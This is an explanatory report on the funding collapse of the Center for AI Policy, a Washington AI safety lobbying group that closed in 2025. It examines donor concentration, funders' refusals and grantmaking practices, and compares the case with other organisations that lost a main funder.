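# Dependence on a few funders as a survival risk for AI safety advocacy groups

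## What happened to the Center for AI Policy?

AI safety advocacy groups are non-profit organisations that press governments to pass laws against the most serious dangers of advanced AI, such as AI-assisted bioweapons and systems that escape human control. They have nothing to sell, so they rely on donations, mostly from a small group of donors worried about catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington organisation, began lobbying Congress for strong AI safety law in June 2023 and ran out of money in May 2025, less than two years later. Several of the funders who turned it down in its last months seem never to have given it anything, so it is less clear whether its donors declined to renew. Many people nevertheless conclude from CAIP that a group relying on a few like-minded donors can close when those donors decline to renew, and they usually advise groups to find different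 kinds of donors early.

### Lobbying, tax status and the donors

Research groups in this field work out what a good AI law would contain. Advocates try to get proposals passed by meeting legislators' staff, drafting bill text, talking to journalists and bringing constituents to Washington. US tax law makes advocacy harder to fund than research. A research institute normally registers as a 501(c)(3) organisation. The law lets its donors deduct their gifts from taxable income but limits its lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without a set limit, but its donors get no deduction, and many foundations, donor-advised funds and employer matching schemes cannot give to it.

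CAIP was a 501(c)(4). It would have struggled to do its work as anything else. Under the fixed formula that a charity can elect, one with a budget of $1.6 million, which was CAIP's in 2025, may spend about $230,000 a year on lobbying. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying disclosures, puts CAIP's reported lobbying at $531,720 from 2024 to mid-2025, or some $350,000 a year. (Disclosure law and tax law count lobbying a little differently, so the comparison is rough.)

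Much of the money for AI safety comes from longtermist funders, donors and grantmakers who prioritize humanity's long-run future. The largest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy advises other wealthy donors. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes many small grants. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $13.0 million in recommended grants to more than 300 grantees over sixteen months. Manifund runs a website where projects publicly ask for money, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes grants and runs its own campaigns.

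The most important funder in CAIP's story is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants made mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes how the grants were chosen that year. Twelve recommenders each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, then revised their estimates after talking to one another. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each recommender and made the final adjustments. The grants totaled about $19.9 million, all of it from Tallinn.

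### From four volunteers to ten staff

In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Policy named Thomas Larsen as chief executive and described itself as "currently funding constrained". It reported first funding from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, without giving amounts. Larsen had inside knowledge of the donors' world, having co-written that LTFF report. Jason Green-Lowe, who began as legislative director and later took over the organisation, recalls that in June 2023 the team was four volunteers with no political experience. CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. Much of the original team then left, and Larsen followed in the spring of 2024, less than a year after founding the group.

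For several months Green-Lowe drafted legislation, managed the staff, recruited new people and wrote every funding application. CAIP hired a director of development only in October 2024. It reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, four months before the money ran out, and averaged about six full-time positions over its life.

CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, first published in April 2024 and rewritten a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The later version would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small federal office block a system's release if it judged the audit inadequate. To promote this bill and about a dozen milder ones, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices and hosted 20 events. Three offices accepted its edits to their own draft bills, according to Green-Lowe, who does not name them, citing Washington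 etiquette. None of the three bills passed.

CAIP's effect on law is uncertain. Green-Lowe attributes its failures to an unusually unproductive Congress, and says the real aim was to have trusted people and finished legislative text ready when an AI disaster makes legislators want to act. Two years of work could not show whether this plan would succeed, so donors had to judge CAIP largely on their opinion of the people running it.

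### Where the money came from

In 2024 money was easy to raise. Green-Lowe describes several donors writing six-figure cheques after a single half-hour video call. He estimates that it took about 80 hours to recruit a new employee and about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year. So he hired as fast as he could find suitable people, at a scale he considered "modest and conservative" given the money that seemed available.

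Public records cover only part of this income. Impala, a website that compiles US non-profits' tax data, lists revenue of $673,200 and expenses of $301,500 for CAIP's 2024 filing year. The surplus equals the group's entire net assets of $371,700, so this is almost certainly its first return. It is unclear which months the return covers, because Impala lists a financial year starting on 1 June, while the tax-authority code reproduced on 501c3 Lookup's *Center for AI Policy* page indicates a year ending in December. If December is right, the return probably covers June to December 2023.

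Impala's summary adds that CAIP did not depend on a single funder for half or more of its revenue. By that measure, CAIP was not a one-donor organisation even at the start, but separate funders can get their money from the same person. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* identifies Tallinn as the primary funder of Lightspeed Grants. In late 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's recommendations in its own published total at Tallinn's request. Most or all of the money that CAIP received from Lightspeed in 2023 and SFF in 2024 probably came from Tallinn.

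The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) granted CAIP $288,000 in its 2024 round. The main group of recommenders accounted for $185,000 of it, a second panel with an interest in freedom for $64,000, and an average across all the recommenders for the remaining $39,000. A third panel, on fairness, recommended nothing. The grant was in the top third of the round by size, but it equaled only 18% of CAIP's 2025 budget, or a little over two months of work. In the same round, SFF recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another 501(c)(4). That is roughly what CAIP needed to run for a year, so Tallinn was willing to pay for lobbying on that scale.

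CAIP spent roughly $1.8 million over 23 months, assuming six posts at the $160,000 a year each that its 2025 budget implies. It had about $150,000 left in May 2025, so its lifetime income must have been close to $2 million. The first tax return and the SFF grant together account for $961,000. The other $1 million or so, most of it presumably from the six-figure cheques of 2024, has no named donor in either record. The tax data also don't show how the first $673,200 was split between Lightspeed and the private donors. These gaps make it impossible to calculate how concentrated CAIP's income was.

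### Who withdrew, and who had never given

In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe names eight parties that turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview, LTFF, Manifund, Macroscopic Ventures (another grantmaker), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a research group), the writer Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. He says none offered a specific criticism of CAIP's work, and he concluded that its reputation among donors had "quietly plummeted".

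Most of the eight refusals seem to have come from funders that had never given to CAIP, so CAIP lost hoped-for grants rather than money already built into its budget. Open Philanthropy's published grants include none to CAIP. LTFF sent its rejection in March 2024, during what Green-Lowe remembers as the good year, so it cannot reflect a change of heart in 2025. No earlier gifts from the others are on public record, though this is weak evidence, since Longview leaves most of its grants unpublished and private donors need not disclose theirs. Green-Lowe writes of the institutions that let CAIP down that "we reasonably expected" their support, which could describe prospective donors as easily as past ones.

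When CAIP made its appeal, Tallinn, its only identifiable past supporter, had not refused to fund it, and an SFF grant was still possible for the autumn. If funding nevertheless fell by half, those who stopped giving were probably among the unnamed private donors of 2024. CAIP seems to have lost those donors while also failing to win over the institutions it had counted on.

The two groups may not have been independent of each other, or of SFF. Alexander sat on the main SFF panel in the round that gave CAIP $288,000. Longview, Manifund and MIRI all received money from Tallinn in that round. Impala lists Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, as a CAIP board member. With so few people involved, an opinion about an organisation can reach most of its possible donors within weeks.

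### May 2025

By the time Green-Lowe appealed to the public, CAIP was spending $133,000 a month and held about $150,000, enough for just over a month. Some of that cash had to cover unused holiday pay and an orderly closure. He planned to lay off the whole team at the end of May unless new money arrived. CAIP had no guaranteed income, but he saw five possible sources of significant funding before the end of the year.

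| Possible source | Position in May 2025 | When it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Extremely competitive grant round | Decision in June |
| SFF | Had just announced limits on grants to 501(c)(4) groups | September or October |
| Siegel Foundation | Early talks; had not agreed to accept an application | End of 2025, if at all |
| A private donor | Pledge to a planned 501(c)(3) partner organisation, stuck behind delays at the tax authority | Unknown |
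| Manifund | New appeal for a project on chemical and biological risks, competing with dozens of others | Unknown |

Even if all five had given close to the most he hoped for, they would barely have covered the year's costs and left nothing for 2026. The more immediate problem was that CAIP was about $530,000 short of what it needed to keep its team from the start of June to the start of October. A second SFF grant the size of the first would have arrived too late and covered only about half of that gap. CAIP's tax status also put the SFF grant in doubt and made the private donor's pledge depend on a charity that did not yet legally exist.

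Green-Lowe had considered shrinking CAIP but argued against it. Its two lobbyists covered 535 members of Congress and some 250 committees and subcommittees, and he thought they could not do so credibly without the support of policy and technical experts, organisers and a communications director. When CAIP had tried going without some of those people, congressional staff asked whom the group represented and whom it had consulted, and it had no good answer. Pay was already below the market rate, and when CAIP offered still less in 2024, it attracted candidates with "serious and obvious problems". Non-staff costs made up less than a tenth of the budget. He could have cut the fundraiser's post, but thought that short-sighted because a good fundraiser usually brings in more than the post costs.

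For these reasons, a smaller CAIP would have been weaker, but it may still have been viable, since CAIP had run on five or fewer employees for most of its first year. By May, cuts could not have saved it, because even with half the staff, $150,000 would have lasted only a little over two months. The earlier decision to hire mattered more. Had CAIP stayed at six posts from January 2025, at the same cost per post, it would have entered May with around $360,000 and monthly costs of $80,000, enough to last until mid-September, when SFF might have begun to pay. Green-Lowe insists that the deficit was not a planning failure, and the hiring was defensible on the evidence he had in 2024. But it committed CAIP to a payroll that depended on donors remaining as generous as they had been that year.

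The appeal did not raise enough money. Jakub Kraus wrote in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the group was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding", though new donations might revive it. In CAIP's last normal week, the staff finished estimating the cost of implementing their model bill. By June, CAIP could no longer pay anyone. The corporation and its website remained, and Green-Lowe offered to return full-time if funding became available.

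## Why did the funders decline?

In June 2025, after CAIP had stopped work, Green-Lowe published the replies he had received from five institutional funders. They appeared in the last of seven posts arguing that AI safety donors spend too much on research and too little on advocacy. He chose them to illustrate how vague funders are, but they include more criticism of CAIP than he had mentioned in his appeal for money a month earlier.

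### What the funders wrote

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. It praised CAIP's thinking on policy and acknowledged some progress with policymakers. But it applied an "especially high bar" to 501(c)(4) groups because few donors will fund them, and it thought CAIP's counterfactual impact (what CAIP achieved that would not have happened anyway) fell short of that bar. By then, several other advocacy groups were competing for the same money. Open Philanthropy also doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record was still too weak, though better than it had first believed.

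Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, credited CAIP with developing detailed policy, educating policymakers to some extent and making a start on grassroots support. An ordinary charity can do all of this. CAIP needed 501(c)(4) money, the scarcest kind, mainly for lobbying, which Open Philanthropy considered CAIP's weak point.

Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work but that there were "more promising opportunities in AI policy" than Longview's donors could fund. It expected to find no funding for CAIP for several months, and probably for the rest of the year. Macroscopic Ventures wrote that it had talked to some of its advisers and decided against a grant, but gave no reason.

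LTFF rejected CAIP in March 2024 with a standard form, explaining that it gave no feedback because of the volume of applications. Green-Lowe later got informal opinions from three people connected with the fund, whom he does not name. One thought political advocacy was unpromising in general and was unimpressed by CAIP's results. Another knew too little about CAIP to have a strong view. The third objected in April 2025 that CAIP was conflating two dangers, unreliable AI in critical systems and deceptive AI that wipes out humanity. This person also worried that CAIP would give up honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had openly discussed extinction risk, but got no direct response.

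SFF, by contrast, did fund CAIP. Green-Lowe quotes its recommenders without giving dates, but the comments probably come from the 2024 round, because SFF had not yet decided its 2025 grants when he published. One recommender found more excellent US policy organisations than there was money for. Others thought rival groups had done more to change policy, but did not say which changes they meant.

The dates make it hard to defend Green-Lowe's statement, in his May appeal, that no funder had shared a specific criticism. Open Philanthropy's letter is undated, but he writes elsewhere that the funder made its decision shortly before hiring a governance expert in April 2025, so he had very probably read its doubts before he wrote the appeal. He had certainly heard the LTFF manager's objection by then. He seems to have meant something narrower by "specific". In a later comment, he wrote that he would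 probably have accepted a refusal if a funder had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's remarks were too general. The LTFF manager's objection was fairly specific, although it was one person's opinion and came a year after the fund's decision. The appeal's summary of the refusals mentioned neither Open Philanthropy's doubts nor the LTFF manager's objection.

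The letters may also leave out some of the funders' reasons. Funders gain little by criticising an applicant in writing, and polite refusals tend to be short, so a letter that doesn't mention a problem is weak evidence that the funder saw none.

### CAIP's own failings

Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at CAIP, published his own account after the closure. He at first believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people who knew the funders told him that CAIP's troubles came mainly from CAIP itself, and he came to give its mistakes more weight.

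The mistake Williams heard about most was hiring too quickly. Some employees ended up in jobs that did not suit them, and CAIP lacked important skills such as technical expertise. A restructuring only partly fixed this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, and two members of the founding team left early. Williams would not blame a funder for counting that against the group.

This is the best-supported explanation. It fits Open Philanthropy's view that CAIP's strengths did not match its activities, and Williams reported it despite having good reason to defend his former employer. His informants are anonymous, though, and may have been repeating one another. None of them told him that CAIP had done more harm than good. CAIP was faulted for hasty hiring, but the donors' own generosity in 2024 had encouraged it.

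Green-Lowe puts more weight on Thomas Larsen's departure. He says Larsen "lost interest, mostly for private reasons", and thinks funders relied far too heavily on that fact. A commenter had suggested that donors may have been backing Larsen personally, since he was well connected in AI safety. But the reasons sound less private in Green-Lowe's fuller account. Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought CAIP too weak to succeed in the time remaining before superintelligence. He also wanted to do research and forecasting, which CAIP did not need much. A donor could reasonably give weight to the first two reasons, especially as Green-Lowe agreed that CAIP would most likely fail and thought it worth trying because the stakes were so high.

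The timing doesn't fit well either, because CAIP kept raising money and hiring for months after Larsen left. His exit may have started doubts that took a year to spread, or left donors without the person they would have called for reassurance, but it cannot easily explain a sudden drop in funding in 2025 by itself.

### Distrust of advocacy

Many funders worry that advocacy can do lasting damage. A clumsy group might turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a bad law, and Congress seldom repeals laws. The group might also use up the limited time congressional staff have for the subject, leaving less for better advocates.

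LTFF had argued with its critics about this three years before CAIP closed. weeatquince (2022) complained in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund invited policy applications but almost never paid for new policy projects. Several applicants had told weeatquince that the fund saw serious risks in their work but could not say what the risks were, or that an anonymous person had vetoed their applications. Asya Bergal, one of the fund's managers, replied that she did set a high bar for projects involving contact with policymakers, and could recall three grants to such projects in the past year. She added that the rejected projects had not seemed very valuable even if they went well.

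The two sides disagreed about whether an advocacy group might crowd out others. One critic pointed out that policymakers already hear from lobbyists, think tanks, journalists and officials, so another small group would take up little of their attention. Bergal worried more about the effect on other people who care about the long-term future. If a mediocre group already occupies a niche, she argued, a better founder may decide that the job is taken or feel obliged to work with the existing group, which she had seen happen to other projects. Williams thinks that advocates for the same cause mostly help one another, and gives the example of Representative Bill Foster, who went to other AI safety events after attending CAIP's.

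Fear of harm may have raised the standard that CAIP had to meet, but there is little sign that it was the deciding factor. No one accuses CAIP of doing damage in the published letters, although Open Philanthropy mentioned "heightened sensitivities" around 501(c)(4) groups. The main funders also did not reject lobbying altogether. SFF had backed it on a larger scale elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group.

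Green-Lowe suspects that grantmakers prefer research because most of them used to do it. Using public biographies, he classified the staff who handle AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, and he counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with a little political experience as 15% of an expert each. The total was equivalent to five experts, compared with 19 researchers by a similar method. That ratio of almost four to one is close to his estimate that the field employs three researchers for every advocate.

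Green-Lowe chose the weights himself and left out SFF's anonymous recommenders. More importantly, his theory does not explain why CAIP lost to its rivals. Longview preferred other opportunities in AI policy, and Open Philanthropy explicitly compared CAIP with other advocacy groups. A preference for research could shrink the total budget for advocacy, which would make grants harder for every advocacy group to get. People without political experience could also be bad at ranking advocacy groups, but Green-Lowe would need evidence that they ranked CAIP wrongly.

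A commenter on his appeal who worked in government relations suggested another possible reason. She recalled press coverage that attacked AI safety groups through their wealthy donors, and thought it might have frightened some donors off, though she did not know whether it had affected CAIP's funders. Williams remembers the coverage being worst when CAIP started, yet CAIP raised money easily the next year.

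Another commenter noted that many large funders have investments in AI companies or ties to people who do, which could make them reluctant to support groups that want to slow those companies down. The same commenter was not confident that this had hurt CAIP, and gave the counterexample of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic who also funded CAIP. No one has produced evidence that such ties decided any of the refusals.

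### The dispute over written criteria

Green-Lowe's main complaint is that he never knew what standard CAIP had to meet. He asks how many bills Open Philanthropy thought a group should be able to edit for $2 million, and how many meetings it should hold. If he had known donors' expectations in 2023, he might have planned differently or turned down the job.

His model comes from five years at HomeBase, a consultancy that ran annual grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Applicants knew the scoring rules in advance, and the final rankings were public. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Where numbers were not enough, independent judges checked written descriptions of good work and averaged their scores.

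He would let grantmakers overrule the scores if they explained why. He thinks setting criteria would make people decide what matters before they meet an applicant they like. It would also be cheap. He puts Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants at more than $100 million a year and normal overheads for a foundation at 11% to 15%. Spending a twentieth of those overheads on criteria would provide at least $550,000 a year, enough for a couple of full-time staff.

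Open Philanthropy publishes criteria, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but applies them "holistically". LTFF's managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average is high enough. The threshold was 2.9 when LTFF described the system. Green-Lowe objects that the scores only quantify the managers' hunches. An LTFF manager told him that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it has no common criteria to publish.

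A stronger reply, from one grantmaker, was that applicants would chase the targets. If funders counted meetings with Congress, groups would book hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. Green-Lowe answers that funders can also score the quality of meetings, just as an inspector of homeless shelters can check the beds as well as count them. He thinks few groups would bother to game a detailed scoring scheme for a $1 million grant.

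The harder problem is that nobody knows how to estimate the benefits. An LTFF manager once suggested comparing projects by the "micro-dooms" they avert, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. By March 2024 Green-Lowe had a 15-page estimate of CAIP's contribution in these units, and he sent it to a prospective donor. The manager has since concluded that such calculations are too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on judgement. Green-Lowe thinks even a rough number is better than none.

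CAIP's case shows why a rough estimate may not help a donor much. One major donor told CAIP that it considered how much good a group's favoured laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Suppose a mild bill would do one unit of good and has a 10% chance of passing with a group's help, while a strong bill would do 100 units. The strong bill is the better bet if its chance is above one in 1,000. A donor cannot tell from two years of meetings whether that chance is one in 500, which would favour the strong bill, or one in 5,000, which would favour the mild one.

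Written criteria would probably not have ended the disagreement about CAIP's value. CAIP might have scored well for its 406 meetings and still failed on political skill, which a funder would have to judge largely by asking people in Washington. Plain feedback would have been more useful and needed no scoring system. If Open Philanthropy had explained what lobbying record it considered sufficient before CAIP expanded, Green-Lowe could have hired for it, or hired fewer people.

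### How one refusal can lead to others

Funders learned much of what they knew about CAIP from other people. Green-Lowe reports that some funders cited third parties who thought CAIP was a poor use of money. Macroscopic consulted its advisers. An SFF recommender admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". This is normal practice. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) lists references and endorsements from former colleagues among the usual questions about an applicant. In the 2022 debate, an LTFF manager wrote that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts about a grant, but would probably turn down a policy project if the expert it consulted gave a negative opinion.

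Deferring in this way can be sensible. A recommender who has never worked in Washington cannot tell whether congressional staff respect an organisation or only tolerate it, and someone who works there may know. But if several funders ask the same person, a group can lose several grants because of one mistake. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, so they could easily share advisers. Green-Lowe believes that many of the outsiders grantmakers consult are junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who are their friends. He bases this on private conversations, and no one has established whether the same people advised several of CAIP's funders.

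The refusals then became a reason for others not to give. When CAIP appealed to the public, a commenter warned of adverse selection, meaning that an organisation is likely to have hidden faults if well-informed funders have all declined to support it. He advised against giving unless a donor knew why the funders had declined and disagreed with their reasons, had little respect for their judgement, or knew as much as they did. Green-Lowe could not tell donors much about why the funders had declined, because he did not understand the refusals himself.

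The strength of the warning depends on how independent the refusals were. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder turns down half of all good groups and 90% of weak ones. One refusal multiplies the odds that a group is weak by 1.8. Eight independent refusals multiply them by about 110. If all eight funders followed the same adviser, their refusals would be no stronger evidence than one.

CAIP's eight refusals are weaker evidence about it than eight independent refusals would be. LTFF's came a year before most of the others. Manifund, which Green-Lowe had listed, replied that it had not spoken to CAIP before and was happy to handle donations for it. However, Open Philanthropy had studied information from CAIP for several months and raised its opinion of the lobbying as a result, so it was not just repeating gossip. Longview also investigated. SFF's grant shows that funders with overlapping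 contacts could still reach different conclusions.

Outsiders who see only that a group is short of money also have trouble telling whether funders judged it unfavorably or lacked the money or time to support it. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, one of the funder's grantmakers explains why groups that Coefficient rates highly may still need funds. Some are waiting for staff to review them, and others could use more money well, but not quite well enough to meet the bar. The same grantmaker reports having private information that counts against some groups SFF has funded.

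Even donors who admired CAIP hesitated to give. One had ranked it among the best options the year before and gave $10,000 after sleeping on the decision. Another found its proposals compelling but would not donate alone, because relationships in Congress take years to build and a gift would achieve little if CAIP closed anyway. That donor wanted an agreement under which nobody paid unless the total was large enough. Green-Lowe suggested Manifund, where CAIP would receive nothing unless it raised at least $50,000, though that amount would have paid for less than two weeks of its work.

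## What happened to other organisations with one main funder?

Of four organisations that lost their main funder and have reasonably good financial records, only Guarding Against Pandemics collapsed. Almost all its money had come from one man, and it had little more than a week's warning. Two nuclear arms control groups lost about a quarter of their income, with nearly three years' notice, and kept operating. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum and a conference venue, got through 2025 mainly on individual donations but had almost no money to spare.

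### Guarding Against Pandemics

Guarding Against Pandemics was the closest of the four to CAIP in form. It was a 501(c)(4) group in Washington that lobbied for government spending on pandemic prevention. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political groups, the group's main funder was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His brother Gabe ran the group.

It was much bigger than CAIP. In 2022 it hired 26 lobbyists and spent over $1 million lobbying Congress, according to InfluenceWatch's page on Gabe Bankman-Fried. It took in $23.7 million that year and spent $27.9 million, including $11.7 million in grants, according to tax data compiled by the website Siviq.

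FTX collapsed in November 2022, after the first damaging press report on its finances came out early that month. Little more than a week after the report, the whole team at the FTX Future Fund, one of the company's philanthropic arms, resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour "many committed grants". Gabe Bankman-Fried left Guarding Against Pandemics the same month, and the group's income for 2023 was $25.

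On paper, the group had a reserve of $7.6 million in net assets at the end of 2022, including $4.3 million in cash. The cash would have covered about three months of spending at the 2022 rate, even if the group had stopped making grants. Most of the rest was its headquarters, a townhouse on Capitol Hill. Washingtonian's *This Capitol Hill Rowhouse Linked to Sam Bankman-Fried Is for Sale* (2023) reported that the house was on the market in January 2023 for $3,289,000, the price the group had paid the previous April.

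The sale never happened. FTX's new managers told a court they believed the group had bought the house with misappropriated customer funds, and the seller took it off the market, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's notice *Property Linked to FTX Customer Funds Pulled From Market*. The federal government later moved the property into escrow while the litigation continued, and the group wrote it off as a loss.

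The group spent most of its cash on legal fees, which came to $2.8 million in 2023, nearly five times its payroll. It reported no fees to outside lobbyists that year. By December it had $292,000 in the bank and one board member. A larger reserve might not have saved the group, because the reserve had come from the same donor, whose creditors had a claim on it.

### The nuclear groups after MacArthur

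The MacArthur Foundation, a large US foundation, had funded work on nuclear risks for about 40 years. By its own estimate, it supplied around 45% of the philanthropic money for civil society groups in the field. At the end of 2020 it decided to stop, as it recalls in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*.

The reason lay in the foundation's own goal, set in 2015, of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. An outside evaluation later found no "clear line of sight" between the strategy and its intended results, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. The foundation accepted that its grantees had made a difference in other areas of nuclear policy. One grantee, the Arms Control Association, was puzzled that the board had not simply chosen a more achievable goal.

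That group was receiving $400,000 a year in general support from MacArthur, a quarter of its $1.6 million budget, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost a slightly larger share of its budget. In *'A big blow'*, its executive director, John Tierney (2021), put the loss at $335,000 a year out of about $1.2 million, or 28%, and said the grant was the Center's largest. Both are advocacy groups in a broad sense, trying to influence nuclear policy mostly through research and public education. The Center leaves lobbying and election work to a sister organisation, the Council for a Livable World. Neither group needed the scarce 501(c)(4) money that CAIP did.

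They also had time to prepare. MacArthur planned to keep paying until the end of 2023 and set aside about $30 million for a last round of grants. Tierney remembers hearing about the exit in late spring 2021, while Inside Philanthropy dates the foundation's email to grantees to February. Rachel Bronson, who led another grantee, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was grateful for the three years' notice but still called the exit disruptive.

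The Center seems to have survived the loss comfortably. Impala puts its 2024 budget at about $1.3 million, slightly more than before. Grantable, another site that compiles tax data, lists total assets of $6.4 million for 2024, up 7% in a year. That would cover nearly five years of spending, although the Center may not be free to spend all of it. It was still publishing in November 2026.

The Arms Control Association has less financial slack. For its 2024 filing year, Impala lists income of $1.6 million, costs of $1.8 million and a deficit of $228,000. Its net assets of $1.6 million equal about 11 months of costs. Its largest grant in 2024 was about $234,000, so no single funder had taken MacArthur's place. These figures may still include some MacArthur money, in which case the underlying position was worse. In the summer of 2025, its director, Daryl Kimball, asked members for $50,000, less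 than 3% of a year's costs (Kimball 2025).

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure is a 501(c)(3) charity, not an advocacy group. It runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. In its fundraising appeal for 2026, Lightcone says that institutions that once supported it stopped or reduced their funding because of "political or institutional constraints", not because they thought its work was poor value.

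FTX no longer existed, and Lightcone had to pay a settlement to its bankruptcy estate. Jaan Tallinn helped with $1.7 million, partly as an advance on future gifts. Lightcone will receive only half of what SFF's recommenders award it until he has withheld $1.29 million. About half of those recommenders have historically had to abstain from decisions about Lightcone, because SFF has strict conflict-of-interest rules and many recommenders are friends of Lightcone's staff.

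Open Philanthropy's withdrawal is harder to classify. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there who had worked on earlier Lightcone grants, said that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, had left this broad area of work. Open Philanthropy therefore never decided whether to continue. Rose thought LessWrong had been "strongly positive" for AI safety. Lightcone says Open Philanthropy has "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to it. A blacklist would be a decision about Lightcone in particular rather than a change of strategy, even if it had nothing to do with the quality of the work.

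Lightcone turned to its readers and its venue, Lighthaven, for money. In 2025 the venue earned about $3.2 million, roughly half of Lightcone's total income, but cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest. It therefore used up $400,000 in donations and contributed nothing to LessWrong, even though its income made Lightcone much less dependent on donors by the usual measures. Lightcone also estimates that adverts on LessWrong would bring in only about $40,000 a year, against costs of more than $1 million.

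Lightcone therefore needed $3.1 million in donations in 2025: $400,000 for the venue's shortfall, about $1.7 million for its other projects, and $1 million for an interest payment postponed from 2024. It raised almost exactly that amount, but without extra money from SFF and another fund in the middle of the year, it would have had to borrow to pay the overdue interest. It needed about $2 million more for 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

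LessWrong had 4.2 million users in 2025, and some donors who gave thousands of dollars said they were repaying years of benefit from the site. An advocacy group would find this hard to copy. CAIP, for example, most directly served congressional staff, who could not pay for its help.

### Three reasons for losing a funder

| Organisation | Main funder's share of income | Why the money stopped | Notice | Reserves | Outcome |
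|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding Against Pandemics | Nearly all | Funder collapsed | Little more than a week | $4.3 million in cash and a house it lost | Income of $25 in 2023 |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | 28% | Funder changed strategy | Nearly three years | Assets worth almost five years of spending in 2024 | Active in November 2026 |
| Arms Control Association | 25% | Funder changed strategy | Nearly three years | About 11 months of costs | Active in 2025, after running a deficit |
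| Lightcone Infrastructure | Not known | One funder collapsed; others faced constraints | Little from FTX; not known for the rest | Very little | Met its costs in 2025 |

Funders stop paying because they run out of money, change their plans, or think badly of the grantee. The reason affects how much help the grantee can expect from others.

A funder's collapse comes without warning, but it doesn't mean the grantees' work was bad. Soon after FTX fell, Open Philanthropy announced that it might support charities hurt by the collapse, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*. Some recipients still had to worry about their reputation. Stanford University took down its announcement of a $1.5 million gift from FTX's Future Fund. Guarding Against Pandemics, whose director was the brother of FTX's founder, had the least chance of finding a donor to replace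 the founder.

A funder that changes its strategy can help its grantees prepare. MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees flexible closing grants and told other donors where the gaps would be. But the grantees all have to look for new money at the same time. Toma (2022) expected the nuclear field to be short of about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting new funders such as Longview.

When a funder judges one organisation negatively, nobody gives that organisation closing grants or recommends it to other donors. The field may have plenty of money, but it goes to competitors. CAIP's case was closest to this, although most of its known refusals probably came from prospective donors.

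None of the four organisations lost its funding mainly because its funder thought poorly of its work, unless the blacklist that Lightcone describes counts, so they are a weak guide to whether CAIP could have recovered. The two nuclear groups could approach new donors with a good reference from the old one, which CAIP lacked.

### The groups that did not close

Closures also give a misleading picture of the danger, because people write about groups that shut down and rarely about dependent groups that carry on. If 40 of the 50 groups in a field rely on one funder, and a tenth of each kind closes, four of the five closures will be dependent groups. A reader who hears only about the closures may blame dependence, even though dependent groups closed at the same rate as the others. To find out whether dependence raises the risk, one would have to count the survivors too.

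Two other advocacy groups in CAIP's field have relied on a large funder and survived. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Americans for Responsible Innovation grew with large grants from Open Philanthropy. Tristan Williams, the former CAIP fellow, reviewed advocacy groups after CAIP closed and noted that FLI had apparently done little fundraising since Buterin's gift. He thought Americans for Responsible Innovation was probably the safest choice for a donor, though its large grants meant it needed money less than the others.

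FLI can keep operating without another gift from Buterin, at least until it has spent what he gave, and in 2025 it had enough money to make grants itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation is more vulnerable if it needs Open Philanthropy to keep renewing its funding. Its success so far shows how much an advocacy group can achieve with one willing funder, but it has not yet had to manage without that funder.

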